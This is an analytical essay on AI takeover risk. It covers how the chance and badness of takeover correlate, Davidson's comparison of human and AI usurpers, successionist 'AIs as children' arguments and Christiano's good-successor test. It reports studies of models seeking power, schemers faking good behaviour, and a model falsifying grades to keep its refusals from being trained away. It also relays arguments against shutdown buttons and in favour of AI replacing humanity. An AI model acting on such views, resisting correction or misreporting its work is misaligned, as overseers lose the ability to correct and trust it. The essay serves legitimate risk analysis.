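Multiplying the chance of takeover by its badness gives the expected harm only if both numbers describe the same takeovers. The badness has to be an average over the AIs that would seize power. Someone who estimates the chance with one kind of AI in mind and the badness with another can get the expected harm wrong. An AI's values affect both whether it would seize power and how well it would rule, so evidence about one number is often evidence about the other.

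### Training affects both numbers

If training gives AIs humane values, they will have less reason to take power from people, and any that do take it will treat people better. If training goes badly, takeover becomes both more likely and worse. Similarly, drunk drivers are more likely to crash and more likely to be speeding when they do.

Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, takeover has a 2% chance and a badness of 20 out of 100. If it is hard, takeover has a 40% chance and a badness of 90. The expected harm is about 18, the average of 0.4 (2% × 20) and 36 (40% × 90). Multiplying the average chance (21%) by the average badness (55) gives only about 12. That figure is too low because about 95% of takeovers happen in the hard case, so the average takeover has a badness of about 87.

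There is some evidence that an AI's conduct and values do go together. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic, proposes that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that later training picks out and refines one of them to be the assistant that users talk to. If so, rewarding bad behaviour in one narrow area might pick out a character who is bad in other ways too.

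*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) gives examples from models that became broadly misaligned after extra training on a narrow task. When asked what goal they would pursue if nobody controlled them, some answered "world domination" or self-preservation. These one-line answers are weak evidence of what the models would do, but we would expect them if the same training produced both bad conduct and bad values.

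However, an AI can also do harm for the sake of something it considers important. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) had an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B, choose between doing harm and losing its assigned goal. The more important the model judged the goal, the more its answers shifted towards harm. If stronger models are similar, an AI that cares intensely about preventing suffering might be more willing to seize power than one that cares about very little.

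### Most AIs could be humane even if most usurpers are not

An AI's values affect how likely it is to seize power, so the AIs that do are not a random sample of all AIs. Suppose there are 10,000 ways that training could turn out for the first AI able to take over. In 9,000 of them the AI has humane values, and 2% of these AIs take over. In the other 1,000 the AI has alien values, which have little in common with ours, and 30% take over. That makes 180 takeovers by AIs with humane values and 300 by AIs with alien values. The chance of takeover is therefore 4.8%, and AIs with alien values carry out 62.5% of takeovers, although they are only 10% of all AIs.

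This estimate of expected harm counts only the value of the long-run future, leaving out deaths and survivors' losses. Suppose that rule by a humane AI would destroy 20% of that value and rule by an alien-valued AI would destroy all of it. The average loss would then be 28% across all AIs, but 70% across the AIs that take over. Someone who used the 28% figure would put the expected harm at 1.3% of the future's value, when the correct figure is 3.4%.

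The table shows what happens to each number when one of the assumptions changes.

| Assumption | Chance of takeover | Share of takeovers by alien-valued AIs | Badness of a takeover | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 4.8% | 62.5% | 70 | 3.4 |
| Only 0.1% of humane AIs take over | 3.1% | 97% | 98 | 3.0 |
| Only 1% of AIs have alien values | 2.3% | 13% | 31 | 0.7 |
| Both kinds take over half as often | 2.4% | 62.5% | 70 | 1.7 |

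Developers might achieve the second row by teaching humane AIs to accept correction. This prevents the mildest takeovers, so the chance of takeover falls by more than a third but the expected harm falls by only about a tenth. The average takeover gets worse, even though nothing has become more dangerous.

In the third row, better training leaves fewer AIs with alien values, so the chance of takeover and its badness both fall. The change in the last row might come from security measures that stop every kind of AI equally well. It is the only change in the table that lets an analyst adjust the chance of takeover without adjusting its badness.

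Some traits make takeover less likely but would make AI rule worse. The research organisation Forethought discusses them in *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?*, a set of rough notes on the documents in which developers describe how a model should behave. An impatient, cautious and unambitious AI has little reason to fake obedience for years and then attempt a coup. But if an AI ended up in charge, we would probably want it to care about the distant future, care more when more lives are at stake, and take worthwhile risks. The notes still lean towards making AIs less ambitious. They also suggest teaching AIs early on to consider many moral perspectives and to take seriously that they may be wrong, which should improve AI rule and seems less likely to encourage a takeover.

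Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that a misaligned AI that dislikes gambles might accept a small payment for cooperating if it thought it was more likely to receive the payment than to succeed in a rebellion. Such payments would make takeover less likely without improving the AI's values. They wouldn't work on an AI that was almost certain to win, so any takeovers that still happened would tend to be by the most powerful AIs.

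Selection can also favour humane usurpers if, as Aschenbrenner expected, people fight hardest against AIs with terrible goals. In the example, enough resistance could reduce the alien-valued AIs' success rate from 30% to 2%, and usurpers would then be no worse than AIs in general. Whether usurpers are worse than average depends on which AIs would try to take over and which of those would succeed.

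### Davidson on human and AI usurpers

Tom Davidson applies this reasoning to people as well as AIs in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He asks whether it would be worse for an AI to take over the world or for a person to do it with AI's help.

Davidson begins with the average case, in which he thinks AIs compare favorably with humans. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel, and ordinary life often still does when nobody is watching. Developers reward AIs for being kind and helpful, and can monitor them far more closely than a society can monitor its members. He finds today's models more patient, honest and selfless than people are. He expects future AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would, though he admits that developers may accidentally reward very capable AIs for tricking them.

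Davidson compares the humans and AIs that would take over the world, since they aren't a random sample of either group. We know roughly how much human values vary, and most people like happiness, friendship and games. We know much less about the values of future AIs, so the range of possibilities is wider. If only those with bad enough values seize power, the AIs that do so can have worse values than the humans who do, even if AIs have better values on average.

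As an invented example, suppose values are scored so that higher is better, and any human or AI scoring below 30 seizes power. Humans average 50 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, while AIs average 60 with a standard deviation of 30. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, human usurpers average about 26 and AI usurpers about 14. AI usurpers are therefore about 12 points worse than human usurpers on average, even though AIs as a whole are 10 points better than humans.

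Davidson then says that a cut-off based on values is not quite right, because anyone who judges actions purely by their results has a reason to take over, however good their goals are, since power would help achieve them. People hold back mostly because they respect the law, property and other people's freedom. A takeover would therefore show mainly that developers had failed to make the AI *corrigible*, meaning willing to let humans correct it or shut it down. Davidson calls this "only a moderate update" towards the AI having worse values, since corrigibility may be hard to teach for reasons that don't apply to kindness.

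In the worked example, this would mean that the humane AIs' takeover rate may not be far below the alien-valued AIs' rate. If the two rates were equal, alien-valued AIs would carry out only 10% of takeovers. Davidson also doubts that AIs will have truly alien values, because he thinks humans and AIs use much the same concepts to understand the world.

Humans who seize power are not typical either. Davidson expects them to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless. Some might be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. A dictator with unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat people, but might make enormous mistakes that a very intelligent AI would avoid. Overall, Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

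That conclusion compares AIs only with dictators, not with the future humanity would probably have without either. Davidson also sees a weakness in his own case, which is that future AIs will probably get much more of their training from automated tasks such as writing software. These tasks reward steady progress and efficient use of resources, and have little to do with kindness. He worries that AIs with those drives might waste large parts of the future, though he still expects them to create a lot of value.

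### What readers objected

One reader thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Davidson asked whether the difficulty of alignment affects how bad a takeover would be or only how likely it is. The reader answered that it affects both, because it determines whether an AI's values lead it to take over and how bad those values are if it does. The reader also expected automated rewards to make alignment much harder than it has been for chatbots. Davidson's "moderate update" starts from the assumption that AIs mostly have good values, so someone who expects alignment to be hard could accept the update and still expect an AI that takes over to be terrible.

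Another reader rejected Davidson's inference from today's well-behaved models, arguing that an AI clever enough to take over would behave well during training whatever its goals were. This reader already expected such an AI to have roughly random goals, so a takeover would barely change their view of what those goals were. Davidson's inference depends on good behaviour in training being a sign of good values, and it weakens as AIs get better at recognising what their trainers want.

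A third objection was that AI usurpers are more likely than human ones to cause extinction, since hardly any competent humans want everyone dead. Someone replied that past tyrants needed other people to run their armies and economies, but a tyrant with capable AIs could replace nearly everyone. Readers also argued about whether humanity could recover from a takeover. Human dictators grow old and sometimes change their minds, which gives later generations a chance, but Davidson pointed out that a dictator would ask a superintelligence how to stay in power.

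If a little more safety work would prevent a takeover, the AI is probably one that developers came close to aligning, and it may have kept some human values. If so, that takeover would be less bad than the average one, as in the second row of the table. An analyst who multiplies the reduction in probability by the average badness would then overstate the benefit of the work.

### What good behaviour in current models shows

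A low rate of misbehaviour in tests is mainly evidence about the chance of takeover. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven leading models manage a computer system and checked whether the models took more power than they needed. For example, a model asked to create a restricted account for an auditor might also give itself full control of the machine. After correcting for errors by the automated graders, they estimated that the models sought power in between 0 and about 5% of cases. These rates don't show what a model would do with power, because a model that would rule kindly and one that would fill the galaxy with paperclips could both create the auditor's account without taking any extra control.

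Low rates of bad behaviour are less reassuring when an AI can fake good behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines *schemers* as AIs that behave well in training because they want influence later. A schemer could score as well as an AI that wants high marks or one with a patchwork of useful habits. In the discussion of that essay, its author worried even about a schemer with roughly the right values, because it would still be incorrigible. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reliably finding the most concerning behaviours before release remains difficult.

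The reasons why models misbehave are better evidence about how bad a takeover would be. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs. In many of these runs, the model was overeager, either playing along with what it took to be a fictional story or pursuing its task too hard. Neither behaviour suggests a wish to harm people, which is slight evidence that a takeover would be less bad. But pursuing a task too hard is close to what Davidson fears from automated training, and an AI ruler with that habit might waste much of the future without any ill will.

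In other experiments, models broke rules for reasons that look humane. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked models to grade transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The correct grade was "non-compliant". Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade 85.6% of the time when told that developers would use the grade to train such refusals out of future models, and 16.7% of the time when told that developers would instead train away whatever it graded "compliant".

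The model seems to have falsified its grades to protect behaviour it approved of. Lynch and colleagues chose the transcripts because they involved issues that Claude models tend to care about, so 85.6% is not an estimate of how often the model misgrades in general. But the difference between the two rates supports Davidson's view that an AI can have fairly good values without being corrigible.

This finding is some reason to think that humane AIs would override people more often than we had assumed, and so that a larger share of the AIs that take over would be humane. The first change raises the chance of takeover, and the second lowers its average badness. Suppose someone therefore raises the humane AIs' takeover rate in the worked example from 2% to 10%. The chance of takeover rises from 4.8% to 12%, and the badness falls from 70 to 40. The expected harm rises from 3.4 to 4.8, even though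 the average takeover is much less bad.

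## Testing the comparison of AIs to children

People who are relaxed about AIs replacing humanity often call them our children, heirs or descendants. We expect our children to have power one day, so the comparison makes an AI takeover sound like an inheritance rather than a usurpation. The comparison is also an argument, and its premises may or may not be true of AI.

### From "mind children" to a "worthy successor"

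The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised the idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected intelligent machines to carry on human culture without human bodies. They would work for us at first, then leave to seek their own fortunes like grown children, while humanity grew old and faded away.

The economist Robin Hanson turned this picture into an argument. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had warned that machines might outdo humans at everything and destroy what humans value. In a short reply, later reposted on a forum as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, Hanson quoted their warning with "descendant" in place of the words for AI. He said it hardly mattered whether the descendants were machines or meat. In his view, either kind would be more powerful than us and want different things, which is an old problem between parents and children. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind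 Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette, he went further and called future human-level AIs "literally our descendants".

Sutton uses the comparison to question whether people should be able to shut AIs down. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay in which he asks whether parents would want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a gathering of people who think along these lines, an invitation-only symposium that AI market researcher Dan Faggella held in New York in September 2025. Its subject was building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and suggested that AI might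 carry the flame further. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that it would be fine if no humans survived. He said AIs had learned from human writing, so in some sense the human spirit would live on.

Hanson has been a guest on Faggella's "Worthy Successor" interview series, published by The Trajectory. A worthy successor differs somewhat from a child, because parents usually love a child however it turns out, whereas Faggella's successor has to meet a standard. An AI that learned from human culture and then filled the galaxy with something pointless would be a descendant in Hanson's sense but would fail Faggella's test.

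### Every generation replaces the last one

The comparison is most persuasive as a point about ordinary history. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson assumes that culture can change people a great deal, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy over the last 100,000 years, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's pace, thirty years would bring as much change as 1,500 years would now. Our human descendants would then have values very unlike ours, and we might live to see those values and dislike them. These descendants would be "unaligned" even if nobody built an advanced AI.

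Barnett similarly compares AIs replacing humans to one generation replacing another. The people who run the world grow old and die, and people who didn't exist before take complete control, yet hardly anyone calls this a catastrophe. If AIs replaced us, he argues, one group of intelligent beings would again disappear and another would carry on civilisation, so this would be more like the passing of a generation than an asteroid strike. He infers that people who think being replaced by AIs would destroy the value of the future mostly care about preserving the human species as a category.

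In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's reasoning. People worried about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and take people's property, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks AIs are no worse than future humans in either respect, so he concludes that the extra fear is just favouritism towards our own group. Carlsmith points out that this conclusion depends on whether Hanson is right about both comparisons. The first is mainly about how likely a violent takeover is, and the second is about the relative value *v*.

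Hanson's point about human descendants can raise *v* by lowering the value of the human-led future, without making an AI-run future any better. Suppose an AI-run future would be worth 20 by our present standards. If Hanson persuades us that a human-led future would be worth only 25, not 100, *v* rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Someone who accepts this could reasonably want to slow down cultural change as well as AI. Hanson worries about that response. He thinks most people would have voted against most of the changes in history if they had seen them coming, and that a world able to see its future clearly might vote to stop progress.

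That worry also casts some doubt on the idea that we accept being replaced by people with different values, since we may have had no choice. People grow old and die whether or not a new generation is born. In a lethal takeover, however, the older group dies because its successors arrive. One reader of Hanson's essay complained that he had listed the differences between an AI takeover and ordinary change without highlighting that all the humans die in the takeover.

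### How the word "inheritance" changes the estimate

Comparing AIs to children can lower someone's estimates of both the chance of takeover and its badness, even if they have learned nothing new about AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that AIs will end up permanently in charge through a gradual handover and a 10% chance that they will do so by force, for a total of 50%. They rate the badness of the handover at 30 out of 100 and that of the violent takeover at 80. The expected harm is 20 (40% × 30, plus 10% × 80).

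Then they start to think of AIs as children. They now see the handover as an inheritance rather than a takeover, so their chance of takeover falls from 50% to 10%. They also feel some goodwill towards AIs that use force, as parents might towards a violent son, so they lower the badness of that case from 80 to 40. Their expected harm is now 10% of 40, or 4.

Some handovers may deserve to be left out of the count of takeovers. If humans delegated power to AIs and could still take it back, that wouldn't be a takeover. But permanent control is a takeover even if the AIs acquired it peacefully, and a person who thinks a permanent handover would be fine should still count it and rate its badness as low.

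Hanson's Quillette essay contains both kinds of reassurance. He says developers monitor and test AI agents closely, so AIs trying to kill everyone would be a sudden and radical change. This argument is about how likely a takeover is, so it would comfort nobody once one had begun. His claim that AIs are our descendants might still comfort some people then, because it is about who would inherit the world, not whether they would use force.

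Hanson's substitution of "descendant" for "AI" is easy to reverse. The person who reposted his 2012 reply pointed out that we can also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child, but we wouldn't treat either like a son or daughter. AIs may well resemble children more than viruses do, but that needs an argument about the respects that matter. There are at least four: whether the young take on their elders' values, whether they leave their elders alive and with their property, whether the elders can influence them, and whether kinship is a reason to care what happens to them.

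### How children and AIs get their values

Hanson argues that AIs will take on our values because most of what we pass on is culture. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever codes for the behaviour of that person and their descendants. He says that most human "genes" have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. In his view, we are now giving AIs our tendencies towards laughter, love, friendship, law and liberty, and they will pass these on to the AIs they build.

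The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that Hanson is confusing genes with memes, which are ideas and habits that spread by imitation. AIs inherit only memes, while children inherit both, and the combination may be important. Children are told that hurting people is wrong, but most also seem to be born with some capacity to feel bad when others are hurt. They also have bodies that need food, sleep and company, like their parents', so a human generation will still want things like breathable air however strange its opinions become.

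An AI doesn't start with the innate social and moral drives that humans have. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* takes those drives as a possible starting point for designing a future AI that works like a brain, but such an AI would have them only if somebody worked out how to build them in.

Still, culture can pass on a good deal without shared genes, as adoptive families show. Hanson's case is strongest for the first stage of a language model's training, when the model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing. To predict it well, the model has to learn how people talk about right and wrong and what they tend to want. But it may learn these things only as knowledge, just as an anthropologist can describe a religion accurately without believing it.

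In the next stage, developers reward the model for its answers and for completing tasks. This is less like raising a child, particularly when a computer program assigns the rewards by checking whether some software runs. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that learning from human text is safer than this kind of reinforcement learning. It accepts that the apparent niceness of Anthropic's Claude is some evidence for optimism about today's language models, but adds that many of the reasons for optimism have been getting weaker. On this view, AIs may resemble our children less as reward-based training shapes more of their behaviour.

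*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* explains why that could matter even if an AI behaves well now. The less human an AI's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how they will apply in a new situation. The essay also cites as some reassurance how well current systems already carry good behaviour over to new cases.

Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* recounts a conversation between Hanson and Katja Grace that illustrates how a value can be passed on in a damaged form. Grace worried that AIs might just want to make a profit. Hanson answered that people already want that. Grace thought that people want profit mainly as a means to other things, such as being liked. If she is right, an AI could inherit our interest in money without anything that makes money worth having, and Hanson could still truthfully say that the AI had one of our values.

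### Whether the parents are safe, and whether they can teach

Heirs ordinarily wait for their inheritance, and many legal systems refuse to let someone inherit from a relative they have murdered. Children are also weaker than their parents for many years, which gives both sides time to become attached to each other, and they never arrive all at once with the power to push everyone else aside. One person discussing Hanson's 2012 reply argued that human generations have had different values from their ancestors, but have not typically had both the ability and the desire to exterminate them.

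Hanson acknowledges that the parents might not be safe. He says that even without AI, improved descendants would displace older people, who could hope to retire peacefully and live off their investments. But he thinks this would be far from assured in a world that changed as much in a decade as ours would in a thousand years. He concedes that a single AI that suddenly conquered everything would be less likely to respect older people's property than a world of gradually changing minds. He asks worried readers how sure they are that human descendants wouldn't kill the older generation in such a rapidly changing world.

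Even if human descendants are dangerous, that does not make AIs any safer. We also want to know whether we would survive a takeover. If we assume that AIs will treat us as decent children treat their parents, we have already assumed that the takeover would not be lethal.

Developers have more influence over AIs than parents have over children. They choose what an AI learns from and which behaviour earns a reward, and they can repeatedly test and change it. Yet people who compare AIs to children often use the comparison to argue against such influence. Hanson says AI "doomers" want AIs to be enslaved or mind-controlled for ever. In 2012, he compared people who insist on controlling their descendants' values to political totalitarians, and pointed out that brainwashed children revolt us, though he admitted their approach deserved consideration.

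Designing an AI differs from teaching a child in an important way, as the person who reposted Hanson's reply points out, because no AI exists beforehand with values of its own for developers to override. Developers therefore shape the AI's values even if they refuse to look at what they are doing. If one method of building AI would make it friendly to humans and another would make it unfriendly, choosing the friendly method is no more brainwashing than choosing the unfriendly one.

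Sutton's question about the button concerns how people should treat an AI once it exists, which that argument doesn't settle. Parents have no such button and would be horrified to be offered one. But they seldom need it, because a toddler can't do much damage and the courts can lock up a dangerous adult. If an AI could run as thousands of copies and outwit the people responsible for it, there might be no police force able to stop it. That is a reason to want a button, although it would still be wrong to use it lightly on an AI that could suffer.

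### Is kinship a reason to step aside?

Hanson appeals to evolution to support the last premise. He says humans evolved to fear powerful strangers, but natural selection also favours creatures that support their descendants, including very different ones. He concludes that anyone who fights AIs because they are strange is applying the wrong instinct. He compares such a person to someone who wants to stop people from leaving Earth because their descendants in space would one day outnumber the people at home.

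He adds in brackets that some hostility to space might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to do badly there. Most parents are in that position with AI, because their children would have to compete with AIs that a few companies designed. Natural selection gives parents no reason to prefer those AIs to their own children. In any case, we can't learn which instincts to follow from an account of which ones spread.

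Nina Panickssery bases an objection on family feeling in *Why I am not a successionist*. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans, but she prefers her own kind, in the same way that she prefers her relatives to random people with similar qualities. She would not kill or sterilise her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. In her view, successionists go beyond predicting that humanity will end and ask people to choose that outcome and be glad of it.

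She can accept very large changes, as long as each generation comes from the one before and endorses the one after. She says this is roughly how chimps became humans (strictly, the two share an ancestor). She contrasts it with chimps who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The llamas might run the world better, but the chimps would have no descendants. The example is a good one because nobody in it is cruel or dies early, yet the chimps still lose something when their family lines end, and the usual measures of harm to living people could miss most of that loss.

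Panickssery also separates the two claims more clearly than most writers on this subject. She thinks the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe is low in absolute terms, but this does not make her more accepting of AI replacing humanity. If human extinction were nearly inevitable, she would think it worth trying to build a worthy successor, but she objects to choosing one when humanity could survive.

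One reader replied that he also has a hardwired desire to hurt people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it, so people can have an instinct without endorsing it. Another answered that we have good reason to drop an instinct that sabotages our other goals, but can keep a preference if we give up little for it. The first reader thought that preferring humans might mean giving up a good deal, if it left no room for other kinds of happy minds. He wanted a world with many humans and many sentient AIs, not one where AIs replaced humans. He said he would have to meet any successor before accepting it, to find out whether it gave him the joy he gets from watching a child learn.

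Hanson answers this kind of charge by saying that AIs are family too. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from us, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and seem most likely to spread widely in many circumstances. He thinks advanced AIs will meet these criteria well because they are absorbing nearly all the culture they can from us, and he sees DNA as only a temporary way of storing human traits. He expected this argument to change few minds. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, written after he recorded conversations with many people on both sides, he says the best single explanation of their disagreement is how strongly they side with humans against AIs.

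His list gives Panickssery a reply, however. Our human children are also descendants, so an AI that killed or dispossessed them would fail the test of doing little harm to other descendants. Whether AIs deserve a parent's indulgence would then depend partly on whether they take over violently, which we can't learn from the comparison.

Some people in AI seem to regard real parental feeling as a problem. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has heard people at AI conferences say that having children makes people too committed to the human species. That view is hard to reconcile with asking people to welcome AIs as they would a son or daughter. *Worthy successor* arguments avoid this conflict by appealing to merit instead. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the idea of AIs as children spreads partly because it is comforting, which may be why people keep it despite the conflict.

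### Christiano on handing over the future

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, examined the comparison in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). He noticed that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. These people agree that it would be bad to hand the universe to an AI that wanted only paperclips, but they doubt that an AI would realistically want anything so dull.

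Christiano thinks this feeling comes from picturing AIs as children, and that it would be just as accurate to picture them as corporations. While optimists imagine AIs spreading through the universe and making strange art of their own, he imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and doing something like maximising profit. He says this might have moral value, but it isn't obvious. He doesn't call either picture accurate, and he doesn't think any simple comparison can settle the matter.

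*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett's 2024 essay, quotes Christiano's passage. Barnett suspects, partly from a Twitter poll he ran, that many people expect little value from unaligned AI because they imagine the stereotypical paperclip maximiser. That may be true, but the PepsiCo example is harder to dismiss, because a corporation consists of people who grew up in human culture and it can still pursue something that few of them care about for its own sake.

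Christiano separates two questions that people tend to confuse when they sympathise with an AI: whether its welfare matters, and whether it would be good for it to get what it wants. If an AI can suffer, we shouldn't torment it, but it doesn't follow that we should let it decide what happens to every galaxy it can reach. He fears that kind people will argue that AIs' welfare matters and end up persuading everyone that AIs should get what they want. Companies may also build AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic. An automated PepsiCo might seem more human than humans do, and anyone who questioned it would look like a moral monster. He also recognises the opposite danger, that people will be terrible to creatures that deserve their sympathy.

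To decide when handing over would be reasonable, he calls an AI a *good successor* if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must achieve more than 90% of the value of the aligned future. One reader's comment suggests that the threshold could be higher, because if humanity died out, aliens might one day fill the space it would have used, while an AI that spread everywhere could prevent this. If that possibility made extinction worth 0.3, the gamble would be worth 0.93.

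Christiano's test is mostly about what the AI would do with the rest of the universe, so an AI could pass it and still kill people who are alive now. He guessed that unaligned AI in general, by flourishing on its own terms, might recover 25% of the value we would otherwise lose by building it, though he thought further reflection could move that figure to zero or to more than 90%. If we would otherwise lose everything, *v* is about 0.25, which is far below his own threshold, so he wasn't recommending unaligned AI in general.

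He does think some unaligned AIs would pass. "Unaligned" here means only that the AI isn't trying to do what its operators want, so it could still have excellent values. His most ordinary reason is the golden rule. He would be uneasy if the people of Earth harmed the people of Alpha Centauri to benefit themselves, even if the aliens could never repay a kindness. Our relation to an unaligned AI might be similar. He would find the case for giving the AI a chance extremely compelling if it were just like a civilisation picked at random from the same range of possible civilisations as ours. He admits that it would almost certainly differ from such a civilisation in some ways.

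His other reason is a thought experiment, which he calls "completely insane". Humans simulate an Earth and keep restarting it until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. They then show its inhabitants the real world and hand it over to them. Because the inhabitants run on computers, they could think perhaps a thousand times faster than we do and would be safe from ecological disaster. If every civilisation did this, they would all swap homes, which seems better than each running a 10% risk of extinction.

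The problem is that selfish civilisations would accept a new world and keep their old one. So the humans first test whether the simulated people would make the same offer to somebody else, and hand over their world only if they would. If one civilisation in ten passes, the humans need about ten attempts. Christiano adds that we can't be sure we aren't in the simulation ourselves, in which case being generous might get us out.

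Readers pointed out that the test needs to check for more than generosity, because generous simulated people might give the world to anybody who asked. The simulated people must also check that the next civilisation would be careful about its own successor, and so on. One reader doubted that humans could predict how aliens would behave, and thought it might be about as difficult as aligning an AI. Christiano thought it would be easier, since anyone able to rerun evolution could watch the aliens under many different conditions.

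Another reader, who gave special weight to preventing suffering, suggested that *v* could be negative, which the 0-to-1 scale doesn't allow. Pain may be an efficient way to control behaviour, since evolution used it. A superintelligence with no concern for suffering might therefore create vast numbers of worker minds that can feel pain. If those minds suffered enough, a takeover would be worse than an empty universe. Such an AI would fail Christiano's test, but someone who felt a parent's unconditional goodwill towards AIs might still accept it.

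The blogger Scott Alexander sets different conditions in *Should The Future Be Human?*. He asks whether AIs would be conscious, whether they would be separate individuals, and whether they would care about art, science and philosophy. He notes that even a paperclip maximiser would study physics to help it make paperclips, but it might have no use for music.

Even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor, Christiano would strongly prefer to build an aligned one. Humans could then take their time working out what they want, and could still choose to fill the universe with AIs later. He treats a good successor as a plausible fallback if alignment proves too difficult. In 2018, his best guess was that the highest-impact question in moral philosophy was which AIs would be good successors.

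The discussion under his essay came back to how different our human descendants will be. One reader said that values a million years from now might seem as ridiculous to him as making paperclips. Another replied that modern life would look just as bad to a caveman at first, with no caves, no campfires and no hunting, but that once he understood houses and supermarkets, he would see that we had got better at providing what he wanted all along. The first reader wasn't convinced, arguing that the gap between us and a caveman is tiny compared with the changes that genetic engineering and mind uploading could bring.

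## Reading and writing survey questions about takeover

News reports and policy papers often quote a single percentage for the risk of AI catastrophe from a survey of researchers. Many of the survey questions define an outcome partly by how bad it is. The answers therefore depend on both what respondents expect to happen and what they would consider terrible, and readers can't tell either of these from the percentage alone.

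### The two AI Impacts questions

The best-known surveys come from the research organisation AI Impacts. Katja Grace, who wrote *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They contacted researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys' methods lists the 2024 results as still to come, so the figures below are from 2022 and 2023.

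Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey answered two kinds of question about catastrophe. For one kind, respondents had to assume that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The other kind asked how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random. One version named human inability to control AI as the cause, and another set a time limit of 100 years. The table gives the results from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

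| Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad", assuming machines surpass human workers at everything | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment, because humans can't control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Grace added the extinction questions in 2022 because it was unclear how bad an outcome had to be to count as "extremely bad". The medians for the two kinds of question were close, so Grace (2022) inferred that people who had answered "extremely bad" were not just exaggerating lesser disasters.

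The 2023 means fit that reading less well. The mean probability was 9% for an extremely bad outcome, assuming that very powerful machines would exist, and 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment without that assumption. If all respondents considered extinction and disempowerment extremely bad, and thought only very powerful machines could cause them, the 9% should have been the higher figure. The LessWrong commentary *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition* calls the numbers a direct contradiction. One reader replied that the numbers would be consistent if some researchers think severe disempowerment is good, but partly withdrew the point after noticing that they had compared the wrong questions.

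The reader's idea is still worth testing. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so an analyst could count how many people gave a higher probability to extinction or disempowerment than to an extremely bad outcome. Some of them may have answered carelessly, and having to divide 100% among five options may have led some to give the extremely bad outcome a lower probability. But others may really think humanity could lose power without this being extremely bad.

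### How four people would answer

Imagine four respondents who are all sure that very powerful machines will exist. Ruth gives AI takeover a 5% chance and thinks it would be terrible. Omar also thinks it would be terrible, but gives it an 80% chance.

Lena gives takeover an 80% chance and would welcome it. She expects people to have fewer and fewer children until the species dies out, while AIs carry on a better civilisation. Pete also gives takeover an 80% chance, but he expects humans to live comfortably for ever without any power, and doesn't much mind. Each 80% includes a 5% chance of a takeover that turns out horribly.

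| Respondent | Chance of takeover | Answer for "extremely bad" | Answer for extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: unlikely and terrible | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Omar: likely and terrible | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Lena: likely and welcome | 80% | 5% or 80% | 80% |
| Pete: likely and mild | 80% | 5% | 5% or 80% |

Lena could answer the first question in two ways. She might answer 5%, which is the chance of an outcome that is extremely bad by her own values. Or she might put her own opinion aside and answer 80%, because the question is about the effect on humanity rather than the world, and its example of an extremely bad outcome is human extinction.

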